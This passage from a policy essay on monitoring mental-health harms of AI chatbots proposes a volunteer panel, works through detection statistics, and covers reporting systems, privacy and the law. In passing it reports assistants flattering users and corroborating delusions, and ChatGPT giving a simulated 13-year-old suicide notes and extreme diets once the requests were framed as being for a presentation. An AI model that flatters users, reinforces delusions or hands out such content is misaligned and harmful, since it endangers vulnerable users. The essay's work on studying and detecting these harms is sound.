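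Both estimates assume that respondents would hear about a psychotic episode among any of their 150 contacts. If they would only hear about one among their 50 closest, the rate triples. The estimates could be too high because the blog's readers probably know more heavy users of AI than most people do, readers with a story to tell were more likely to answer, and two respondents may have described the same person. But families often hide psychosis, which would make the estimates too low. The survey gives a rough idea of scale and makes a rate of one in 100 very hard to believe, but it can't separate cases that a chatbot caused from those that merely occurred alongside chatbot use.

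### Why cause is so hard to isolate

Psychosis often develops gradually. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use can be an early symptom. Heavy use can also worsen an existing illness. Both cases would leave the same record of long conversations followed by a breakdown.

Other causes are often present. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot had supported. The doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that existing reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but can't establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. Other research is scarce. Only seven of the 119 articles Diel and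 colleagues reviewed focused on AI and psychosis.

None of the sources here shows what would have happened to the same people without the assistant, so none can settle how often assistants cause harm. OpenAI counted its own users but not similar people who don't use ChatGPT. The Danish researchers looked for patients whom chatbots seemed to have harmed, but had no count of those who used chatbots without trouble. Alexander's respondents were judging the cause of someone else's illness. A fair estimate would also subtract any harm that assistants prevent, for instance by persuading a suicidal user to call for help.

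One solution would be to follow users and similar non-users from before they become ill. By a standard calculation, researchers would need to follow almost 90,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the risk of psychosis. To have the same chance of detecting a 10 percent increase, they would need about six million in each group. Even then, users might differ from non-users in other ways that affect their risk.

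## What would a sound opt-in design for AI assistants look like?

A volunteer panel could detect some changes in how users are doing if it asked regular questions and also let people report problems that nobody expected. It could do this with far fewer members than the millions needed to settle whether chatbots cause psychosis, a size no volunteer panel will reach. The most developed proposal for AI mainly covers the reports.

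### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a mechanism for collecting the public's reports about one AI system and acting on patterns among them. They first posted the proposal in 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

Whoever sets up such a mechanism has to choose the system to evaluate, such as ChatGPT, and the affected population, which might include users' families as well as users. The mechanism consists of individual reporting to an administrator, aggregation (combining the reports over time to see how the system behaves) and action when the combined reports meet a condition.

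In one example from Dai and colleagues, hospital staff use an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. Clinicians report its mistakes, and the hospital groups the reports by type of error. If the scribe often makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the company that makes it. In a speculative example, ChatGPT users send transcripts to OpenAI, which restores the previous model if many of them show dangerous flattery. Dai and colleagues know of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually deal with each fault separately.

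Reports can be informative in aggregate even when each one contains very little. In one design, people who believe a bank's loan algorithm treated them unfairly report only their demographic group. If a group makes up 20 percent of applicants but 40 percent of reports, its members report about 2.7 times as often as other applicants. An analyst who assumes that no group is more than 1.5 times as likely as another to report the same harm can conclude that this group experiences the harm at least about 1.8 times as often as other applicants. But the analyst can't check that assumption from the reports.

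Like all spontaneous reports, volunteer reports about AI assistants can't show how common a harm is. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* says that the number of people who received a vaccine is usually unavailable, and CDC's *Advisory Guide to the Interpretation of VAERS Data* adds that the reports contain no rates for unvaccinated people. Even a full count of doses wouldn't show how many affected people didn't report.

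Reports about chatbots have the same gaps. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental harm, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. The accounts describe what people came to believe, how the chatbot responded and what happened afterwards, but they can't show how many people were affected. If one case in ten was reported, there were about 1,850 cases, and if one in 10,000 was, there were 1.85 million. The study recommends prospective surveillance, following people from before any harm occurs.

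### A combined panel

The design below combines methods that other projects have used separately. Nobody has tested them together, and the panel sizes are only examples.

| Part | What it involves | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Core panel | 6,000 people invited at random | Mistaking the problems of keen volunteers for those of users in general |
| Open panel | 30,000 people who sign up themselves | Having too few cases to notice a change |
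| Weekly questions | Sleep, mood, beliefs and reliance, with no mention of AI | Missing harms that people don't notice or don't blame on a chatbot |
| Donated logs | Past conversations, if the volunteer agrees | Relying on memory, and not knowing which model people used |
| Probe prompts | Fixed questions sent regularly to each assistant | Confusing a change in the product with a change in its users |
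| Free-text channel | Reports from anyone, including relatives | Missing harms that the questionnaire doesn't cover |

When The Markup and the Swedish health agency invited people to join their panels, between 5 and 9 percent did. At those rates, a core panel of 6,000 would take between 65,000 and 120,000 invitations. Its members would still be people who said yes, so its figures couldn't be taken as true of all users. Its main use is as a check on the open panel. If 3 percent of core members and 6 percent of open volunteers report a problem, the open panel probably overstates it by a factor of two. Analysts can accept that as long as the factor stays the same. If the open panel's figure jumps to 9 percent after a news story while the core panel's stays at 3, the story has probably changed who joins or what they report. As Meng's formula implies, recruiting more open volunteers wouldn't remove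 this bias.

*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. A question such as "Has a chatbot affected your mood?" would partly measure that opinion. It would be better for the weekly questionnaire to ask how many nights the volunteer slept badly and how often they felt lonely. To track beliefs, it could ask whether they had felt that they had a special mission or had discovered something nobody else would accept. To track reliance, it could ask whom or what they turned to first with a problem, listing friends, relatives, professionals, books and software, and whether they had felt unable to decide something alone. Questions about AI use could go in a separate questionnaire every three months.

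Researchers have to tell participants what a study is for, so volunteers would know its general purpose, and many would join the open panel because they worry about chatbots. But they would still have less reason to think about chatbots when answering a question only about sleep.

Experiments suggest that answers about attachment and reliance are likely to change before answers about general well-being. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were adjusted to be warm and seek a relationship, and others to be cold and avoid one. People with the warm versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and relied on the chatbot slightly more, by 2.7 points.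 The researchers found no benefit to psychological or social health. A panel that asked only about general well-being could therefore miss growing attachment for months.

Outsiders can learn a lot from donated chat logs without the company's help. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their whole ChatGPT history, 202,590 conversations in all. A program on each person's device removed names and email addresses before the upload. The files also recorded which model had answered.

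The researchers found 15,555 conversations about health and had a language model rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers. Depending on the country, the model rated 21 to 26 percent of the conversations as high-risk. When it also had a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. A reviewer who sees only one conversation will miss risks that depend on the user's history. For example, advice to fast may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder in an earlier conversation.

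The high-risk share also rose with each successive main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. That doesn't prove the advice got worse, because people may have brought harder questions to newer models. Longer conversations could also explain part of the increase, because a single high-risk answer made the whole conversation count as high-risk. If each answer has a 3 percent chance of being high-risk, 14 percent of conversations with five answers would count as high-risk, and 26 percent of those with ten. The participants were a convenience sample, and no clinician checked the ratings.

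Researchers can also use logs to check what people say about themselves. Among the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 11.8 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9 percent of those who donated chats had at least one companionship conversation. One such conversation doesn't make companionship someone's main purpose, but a survey that asked only about main purposes would miss most of this use.

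People may write differently if they know researchers will read their chats, so *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked for permission only at the end of the experiment. Karnam and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting past conversations. A monitor that asked every few months would lose this advantage after the first request, because volunteers would expect the next one. The first donation is the most valuable because it covers the time before they joined.

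A probe prompt is a fixed question that a monitor sends to an assistant at regular intervals to check whether its behaviour has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this every hour for more than four months at 189 access points that ten companies offer to programmers. It recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, which can reveal a change even when the answer looks the same. It found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies replied that they couldn't share details.

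*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats such monitoring as a statistical test of whether the model is still the same, which must balance false alarms, missed changes and cost. A monitor looking for harm must also examine the answers, and must ask each question repeatedly because the answers can vary. If 2 percent of answers to a question about medicines are dangerous, asking once a day would reveal almost nothing. With 1,000 repetitions, the monitor would expect 20 dangerous answers, give or take about 4, so a rise to 40 would be obvious. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for this kind of repeated questioning, cites evidence that ChatGPT's accuracy and style have changed while its version label stayed the same.

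Single questions can't reproduce a problem that develops during a conversation. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, used software to simulate 30 users with particular psychiatric vulnerabilities and had each talk to nine chatbots. Across 810 conversations, concerning behaviour built up from one exchange to the next. A monitor should therefore include long, scripted conversations among its probes and run them in the consumer apps, where memory and the company's standing instructions may change the answers.

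A probe shows only what the product does. If probe results change but the volunteers' answers don't, the product change may be harmless, or its effects may be slow to appear. If the volunteers' answers change but probe results don't, analysts should first look for other causes, such as the season, the news or a change in how people use the assistant.

The free-text channel is close to what Dai and colleagues propose. Almost half of the 185 accounts of mental harm came from someone close to the person affected, so the channel should accept reports from people who don't use the assistant. Dai and colleagues warn that people may try to manipulate such a system, as they do when they flood a product with bad reviews. The designers should therefore never conclude from the number of free-text reports alone that harm has increased. If a new complaint keeps coming up, they can add a neutral question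 about it to the weekly questionnaire to measure how often respondents experience the problem.

### Comparison groups

A heatwave could raise the panel's rate of poor sleep, so analysts need to know what happened to similar people who weren't exposed to the suspected cause.

Light users are the easiest comparison group to find, but heavy users may differ from them for reasons unrelated to the assistant. For example, people who can't sleep have more time to talk to a chatbot at night. It is therefore safer to compare how much each group's sleep changes than how well each group sleeps. Minutes of use may also be the wrong way to divide people into groups. In the experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but daily time spent on AI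 made no difference to the size of the reduction.

Users of another model are a better comparison after an update, but they chose their assistant, and some people use several. Volunteers may also not know which model they are using. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models mid-chat when the conversation became sensitive or emotional. Volunteers' accounts of which model they used would therefore be least reliable for the conversations that matter most, which is another reason to collect logs.

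A company can create comparison groups by releasing updates in stages. For example, paying users might get a new version in week 5 and everyone else in week 9. If poor sleep rises among paying users in week 5 and among the others only in week 9, the update is a likely cause, because something like a heatwave would have affected both groups at once. But this method needs a gap of several weeks between releases. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update to everyone in two days, so a weekly questionnaire could not have compared users who had the update with users who didn't.

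The cleanest comparison would still come from the company randomly assigning half of the consenting volunteers to stay on the old version for a month, without telling any volunteers which version they had. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial by OpenAI, in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT for 28 days.

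Researchers can also randomise without the company's involvement, as Mozilla did with its dummy button on YouTube. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers paid participants $80 for completing the long break and $5.71 for the short one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 81 percent of the long-break group and 92 percent of the short-break group kept to the rules.

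Loneliness fell more in the long-break group, by 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Two weeks after the break, the difference was 0.16. People in that group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being didn't detectably change. The other group took a one-day break to make the purpose harder to guess and to keep the two groups from dropping out at different rates. Dropout still differed, as 76 percent of the long-break group answered the final survey but only 66 percent of the short-break group did. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and some may have expected to feel better. The effect is plausible, but the trial was designed to detect effects three times as large, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the figure.

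A panel of 36,000 could do that. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups, less than a tenth of the panel in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. The trial would measure the effect of having an assistant at all, including any harm done since launch, which no baseline collected after launch can reveal.

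### How long it would take to notice a change

A useful starting point is OpenAI's figure for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15 percent of users a week. If the panel's questions measured a problem this common, and all 36,000 members used an assistant and answered correctly every week, the panel would have:

36,000 × 0.0015 = 54 cases a week

Now let the problem become 20 percent more common, which adds 10.8 cases a week. For independent cases, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, here about 7.3, so one week isn't enough to distinguish the rise from chance. Over *n* weeks the extra cases add up to 10.8*n*, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to √(54*n*). The rise reaches three standard deviations when:

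10.8*n* / √(54*n*) = 3

This gives *n* = 4.2, so the monitor would notice in four to five weeks.

Real answers contain errors. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the questions identify about 43 of the 54 cases. With a specificity of 99 percent, they also wrongly count 1 percent of the other 35,946 people, which adds about 360 false cases. The weekly total is about 403, of which one in nine is real. The same 20 percent rise now adds only 8.5 cases to a total that varies by about 20 from week to week, so the accumulated increase takes about 49 weeks to reach three standard deviations.

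A second check would help a great deal. Suppose the monitor sent a few more detailed questions to everyone who seemed to have the problem, and the answers ruled out 95 percent of the false cases without losing any real ones. The monitor would then need seven to eight weeks.

| | Cases counted per week | Extra cases after a 20% rise | Weeks to reach three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 54 | 10.8 | 4 to 5 |
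| 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 403 | 8.5 | 49 |
| The same, with a second check | 61 | 8.6 | 7 to 8 |

These are the times when an average run of data would cross the threshold, so the monitor has only about an even chance of detecting the harm by then. An 80 percent chance would take about seven weeks with perfect answers and about 80 weeks with imperfect ones.

The calculation also assumes that analysts know the baseline exactly. If they had to estimate it from ten earlier weeks, the wait with perfect answers would grow from four weeks to seven. With imperfect answers and no second check, even a year of earlier data would be barely enough, and confirming the rise would take well over a decade.

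The other assumption is that the weeks are independent, which is false when the same people report the same problem again. Someone who is dependent on a chatbot this week probably will be next week too. If the same 54 people report a problem in January and February, the February reports don't identify anyone new. If each episode lasts four weeks on average, a count that is high by chance tends to stay high for several weeks, and the monitor would need about 25 weeks even with perfect answers. Counting only new episodes, of which there would be 13 or 14 a week, would reduce this to about 17.

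People who misread a question every week add about the same number of false cases before and after an update, so comparing the panel with its own past partly cancels their errors. But if specificity slipped from 99 to 98.976 percent after the update, the extra false cases would look exactly like the 20 percent rise. The correction formula for symptom surveys can't solve this, because researchers would have to interview hundreds of thousands of people to measure specificity that precisely.

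### Which harms the design could detect

The design would work best for common problems. If 8 percent of members usually sleep badly, analysts would expect 2,880 reports of bad sleep each week, with a standard deviation of about 51. A rise to 8.4 percent would add 144 reports in one week, almost three standard deviations. To find out whether an update was responsible, analysts might compare two groups of 18,000, one with the update and one without. Detecting a difference of that size would then take four to five weeks, because chance affects both groups.

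Loneliness, time spent with other people and reliance on software for decisions should be about as easy to track, if enough people report them. Donated logs could reveal wrong doses and flattery even when users didn't notice them. Probes could reveal a sudden change in an assistant within a day.

This design couldn't reliably detect severe, rare harms. At the usual rate, about ten of 36,000 people would have a first episode of psychosis in a year. If assistants raised the risk by 10 percent, there would be one more. Volunteers might report such cases in the free-text channel, and researchers could study them in detail, but they couldn't calculate a rate. People in a severe crisis are also likely to stop answering questionnaires.

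A very slow increase in harm would be hard to separate from other changes over several years. The design would also miss most harm to people who don't use the assistant, such as someone whose partner sends them chatbot-written messages. It would leave out children unless a parent agrees, and a parent answering for a teenager may know little about what the teenager tells a chatbot.

### Why not use the companies' own logs?

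One objection to a volunteer panel is that AI companies already have much better data. OpenAI's 0.15 percent comes to 1.2 million people, so a 20 percent rise would add 240,000, more than 200 times the standard deviation. The same rise would add only 11 cases to the panel. Automated classifiers can also process conversations at little cost, without depending on people remembering to answer. Phang and colleagues ran them on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations.

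This objection is right for harms that are visible in the text. An outside panel would be a poor way to count flattering answers if the company counted them honestly and published the results.

Conversations don't show how people's lives are going. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person over several months. Someone who talks less to Claude may be spending more time with friends or may have moved to ChatGPT. A company also has few records of people who don't use its product, one of the groups its users should be compared with.

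A company could overcome some of these limits. Phang and colleagues linked 4,076 answers from a survey inside ChatGPT to the users' accounts and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for three months. In principle, OpenAI could run most of the combined panel itself. It would still have trouble reaching people who had stopped using ChatGPT, and outsiders would have to trust its definitions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods develop and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If the published share fell from 0.15 to 0.10 percent, readers couldn't tell whether users were doing better or the classifier had become stricter.

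The two sources would be most useful together. Volunteers could let a company attach its classifier's results to their weekly answers without sharing their conversations. If people whose chats are flagged later sleep worse or see their friends less than similar users, the classifier is probably measuring something important, and the company can apply it to everyone. If they don't, the count of 1.2 million is weaker evidence of harm than it seems.

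### What a one-year pilot should test

A pilot with about 3,000 people, a third of them invited at random, would be too small to monitor rare harms, but it could measure the quantities assumed in the calculations above.

How quickly a panel can detect a harm depends partly on how many volunteers stay. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them (37 percent) about a year later. If a panel of 36,000 shrank to 37 percent of its size, the wait to detect a harm, which is four weeks with perfect answers, would become eleven. Influenza surveys keep a much larger share of their volunteers, but they contact them every week. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. A monitoring program should keep surveying such people, because they may have stopped after a bad experience, and their later answers show how they get on without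 a chatbot.

The pilot could also test the wording. A random half of the volunteers would get questions that mention AI, and the other half would get the same questions with no mention of it. If 11 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second reported poor sleep, the organisers would know that mentioning AI had changed the answers. They could also tell a separately drawn random half about the request for chat logs in advance, to see whether expecting it changes what people write.

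The organisers should then check whether the system can detect a known change. Most people lose an hour of the night when the clocks go forward in spring, and answers to the sleep question ought to show it. A long outage at one AI company would similarly test the questions about reliance. Someone outside the team could also add invented cases to a copy of the data and see how long the analysts take to find them.

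Accuracy would be the most expensive thing to measure. To estimate a specificity of 99 percent to within half a percentage point, clinicians would have to interview about 1,500 people who don't have the problem, or half of the pilot's participants. This would be worth doing for at least one rare outcome, because if specificity turned out to be 97 percent, the full panel would need almost three years instead of 49 weeks to detect a 20 percent rise. In that case, the organisers should either add a second check or drop that outcome.

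## Who should run such a system, and what happens to a report?

A reporting system reduces harm only if someone reads the reports and someone can change the product. Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of administrator: the developer, an organisation that uses the product, and an outsider. Outsiders include public agencies and private bodies, which differ enough to compare separately.

| Administrator | Access to data | Power to act | Reason to look away |
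|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI | All conversations, user numbers and update dates | Can change or withdraw the model | Bad results cost it money and reputation |
| Organisational customer, such as a hospital | Its own staff's reports and the tool's output | Can restrict use or press the supplier | It chose the tool and may be liable |
| Public agency | Reports, plus whatever the law lets it demand | Can investigate, warn the public and sometimes fine | Its political leaders may favour the industry |
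| Independent body, such as a charity or university | Reports and donated data | Publicity and lawsuits | Its funders may prefer some findings |

The developer can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users. But Dai and colleagues warn that a developer may define the problem too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them to itself. If the results stay private, outsiders can't tell whether a month with no published reports was harmless.

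An organisation that buys an AI tool for work, like the hospital with the AI scribe, is well placed to monitor it. But most people who confide in a chatbot have no employer or hospital monitoring the product for them.

Independent bodies have the least data, and platforms have sometimes shut them out. They also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension for checking Uber couriers' pay, which no longer exists.

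For a volunteer panel, dividing the work seems most promising. An independent body would collect the answers and publish the results, a public agency would have the power to make companies respond, and the companies would supply usage figures. They should all agree in advance on what result triggers action, because a company will have a reason to dispute the threshold once a bad result arrives.

### Searching for patterns or forwarding complaints

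The agencies that run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System search its reports for patterns, and a single report matters mainly as part of one.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) instead forwards complaints to the company concerned, which has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it needs longer. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and forwarded 90 percent of them. Companies answered 99.6 percent of these on time. They closed 37 percent with a practical remedy, such as correcting a credit record, and fewer than 1 percent with money. In 53 percent of cases, the customer got only an explanation.

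Forwarding a report to the company does more for the person who complains and leaves a record of how companies behave. For example, 31 percent of student loan complaints got no timely answer, compared with less than 1 percent of all complaints. But forwarding works poorly for diffuse harm, because a company can't resolve a slight rise in loneliness across many users by replying to one of them.

Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new laws that resulted from patterns in these complaints, but the CFPB describes its work differently. *The Bureau's enforcement work* lists complaints among the sources that may lead the agency to open an investigation, and *Your voices help drive our work* calls them essential to how it sets priorities. *Four million complaints* mentions a growing number of complaints about credit reports alongside new rules that the agency had started to draft. Littwin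 (2016), whom Dai and colleagues cite on forwarding, also writes that the agency uses complaints to inform enforcement.

These statements are general, and an agency has an interest in telling people that their complaints matter. The best specific example is the case against the student loan company Sallie Mae and its spin-off Navient, which had to pay servicemembers and veterans $90 million in compensation. *CFPB complaints help recover $90 million for servicemembers*, by the American consumer group PIRG, says that complaints to the CFPB helped build the case, although other federal agencies brought it.

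So the claim that complaints led to no enforcement is probably too strong. It may still be true that complaints contributed evidence to cases but did not start any. None of these sources describes an investigation that began when somebody searched the database and found a pattern.

### When an agency loses interest

A public agency's willingness to act can change with its leadership. *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), from Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, counts 47 enforcement cases that the CFPB had dismissed or ended early. It reports that the agency's current leadership had started only one.

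In August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing customers' own descriptions of their complaints. For more than a decade, customers could choose to make these descriptions public. The CFPB said they were unverified and offered a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences", which could mislead consumers and damage companies' reputations. It still collects complaints and shares them with other agencies, and it moved the descriptions it had already published to another part of its website.

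Scott Pluta, who used to run the agency's complaints office, disagrees. In *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, Pluta (2026) points out that the agency published an account only after the company confirmed that the person was a customer, and that the company could publish a response beside it. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) describes repeatedly using the accounts, as a reporter, to find and investigate problems.

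The CFPB is right that people who complain aren't typical customers, but that is a weak reason to hide their accounts, which can reveal unexpected problems. Hiding them also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the agency has missed something. The founders of an AI monitor could guard against this by requiring publication in its charter and giving a second institution a copy of the data.

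### Twenty reports to OpenAI

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested what happens to reports that users send to OpenAI. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers created a ChatGPT account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily answer, they sometimes added that the request was for a presentation. Its answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

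The next day, the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. They monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks and received one reply, seven days after the reports. CCDH says the reply didn't identify which report it was about, address the harmful content or explain how to take the matter further.

Because all 20 reports came from one account on one day, OpenAI may have grouped them and sent a single reply, so the result doesn't show that it ignores 95 percent of its users. The company could also have read the reports or added them to a database without writing back. Even so, a child who reported dangerous advice would have waited a week for an answer that didn't address the advice. Banks face a deadline and a public record of late replies, which probably helps explain why they almost always answer.

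A monitor could combine the best parts of both American systems. It would give each person a reference number and, with their consent, forward their report to the company with a deadline for a reply. It would also add the report to a file that analysts search for patterns. Someone in immediate danger needs a different route, so the form should list crisis services before it asks any questions.

### What a chat history gives away

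The people who run a monitor would hold some very private material. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used a language model to look for health information in 179,057 conversations from donated ChatGPT histories. The histories came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and were also used in the study of health advice. The model found health information in 21 percent of the conversations and rated 3.6 percent as a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they combined a stigmatised illness with a precise location.

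The downloaded files also contained notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users, more than 95 percent of them without an explicit request from the user. Some made a passing symptom look like a permanent diagnosis. Volunteers may therefore donate notes they have never seen. A monitor that doesn't need these notes should delete them before the upload.

Removing names doesn't make a chat history anonymous. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed every message their filter flagged for stating a fact such as the user's age, gender or religion. They then asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. The table gives the model's scores for 1,057 people, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

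| | Language model | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The model needed no more than the first 5 percent of messages for at least half of the people whose country or gender it got right. Some of these inferences are easy, since a history in Portuguese probably comes from Brazil. Country and gender alone don't identify someone, but a long history may also reveal an occupation, an illness and a family dispute, and a relative or colleague might recognise the person from that combination.

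The model mistook about half of the women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Analysts who want to divide reports by age and sex should therefore ask volunteers for both, because relying on a model's guesses could put an increase in harm among older women in the figures for young men.

### What privacy costs in detection

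Each way of protecting donated chats removes something that analysts might need. The most obvious protection is a program on the volunteer's device that deletes personal details before the upload. If it deletes only names and addresses, a reviewer can still follow most conversations. A stricter program would remove much more of what analysts need. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages, and about one in nine of the flagged messages concerned the person's mood, personality or mental state. Deleting every flagged message would therefore remove some 50,000 messages of the kind that someone monitoring emotional dependence most needs to read.

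The program could instead send only labels for each message, as in Cheng and colleagues' study. But if researchers later suspect a harm that has no label, they can't go back and look for it. They also can't check whether the labels were right.

Aggregation means publishing totals for groups and nothing about individuals. To prevent anyone from recognising a person in a small group, a monitor might publish only counts of ten or more. If severe delusions among men under 25 then rose from two cases a month to eight, the public table would omit both figures. Analysts inside the organisation could still see the increase, so the rule would mainly hinder outsiders who want to check their work.

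Zaman and Garimella recommend restricted access, in which approved researchers work with the data in a secure system and sign an agreement not to identify or profile anyone. This keeps the most information for detection, but it slows research and reduces the number of people who might notice something unexpected. It also leaves a large store of private text that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

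For a panel looking for unknown harms, restricted access and light redaction seem the best compromise. The organisers could delete the text after a fixed period, such as two years, and keep only the labels. That would limit the damage from a leak, but nobody could then check older conversations for a problem discovered later.

### Organised false reporting

An open reporting form is easy to manipulate. A rival company could pay people to submit false complaints, and users angry about a discontinued model could submit so many reports that the total became meaningless. The CFPB believes its own system has been manipulated in a similar way.

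| Year | Complaints to the CFPB |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

In 2025, 88 percent of complaints to the CFPB concerned credit reports. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blames the growth in complaints on social media influencers and on credit repair firms, which promise to improve people's credit records. The agency also says the growth coincided with the use of language models and AI agents, which let people submit duplicate and baseless complaints in bulk.

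AI can't fully explain the rise in complaints, because they nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People with genuine grievances can also use AI to write their complaints. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, but a single credit bureau returned more than 90 percent of them. That bureau may be unusually good at recognising fraud, or unusually quick to dismiss complaints about itself.

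Whatever the cause, the totals are now very hard to interpret. Georgians sent about 22 times as many complaints per person as Vermonters. Lenders and credit bureaus are unlikely to treat Georgians 22 times as badly as Vermonters, so most of the difference probably comes from who complains and how often.

A rate limit, such as one report per account each week, stops someone from sending thousands of reports from one account. It does little against someone who can open thousands of accounts, so the system also needs an identity check. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could rely on banks to confirm that someone was a customer. A volunteer could similarly prove that they have a ChatGPT account, ideally without letting OpenAI see what they reported.

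Identity checks can exclude some reports, because someone recovering from a delusion may not want to give a name and relatives may have no ChatGPT account to confirm. The free-text channel should therefore accept unverified reports as leads but count them separately.

Identity checks also don't stop real people from coordinating their answers. If an open panel of 30,000 volunteers normally records 45 cases of emotional attachment a week, nine members could fake a 20 percent rise by lying every week. To exclude people who join for this purpose, analysts could count only volunteers who joined before the update or news story in question.

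A panel invited at random is much harder to infiltrate. Suppose 10,000 of an assistant's 200 million users join a campaign. If they are as likely as anyone else to accept an invitation, a panel of 6,000 will contain 0.3 of them on average, so probably none. If they are ten times as likely to accept, it will contain about three. Three could matter for emotional attachment, where only nine cases would be expected, but not for poor sleep, which hundreds of members report every week.

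### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York deal mostly with serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to a person's health, even if the AI system caused them only indirectly. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore qualify. A proven increase in psychosis could also qualify, but someone would have to detect the increase first.

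The Act's stronger rules on post-market monitoring require companies to collect data on how a system performs after its release. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and don't normally cover a chatbot used for conversation. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models suggests collecting users' feedback and offering anonymous reporting channels. The code focuses on a few severe risks, of which large-scale manipulation comes closest to a diffuse harm.

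Members of the public can complain to a national authority under the AI Act, but only if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot may not know whether any rule applies. Dai and colleagues observe that the Act and similar policies call for public feedback only in general terms.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must also give the public a way to report such incidents.

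This public channel is useful in principle, but the definition excludes almost everything a volunteer panel would look for. It covers events such as injury caused by loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An update that made millions of people slightly lonelier wouldn't count. Even one that contributed to a hundred separate suicides over a year probably wouldn't, because the deaths would not be a single incident.
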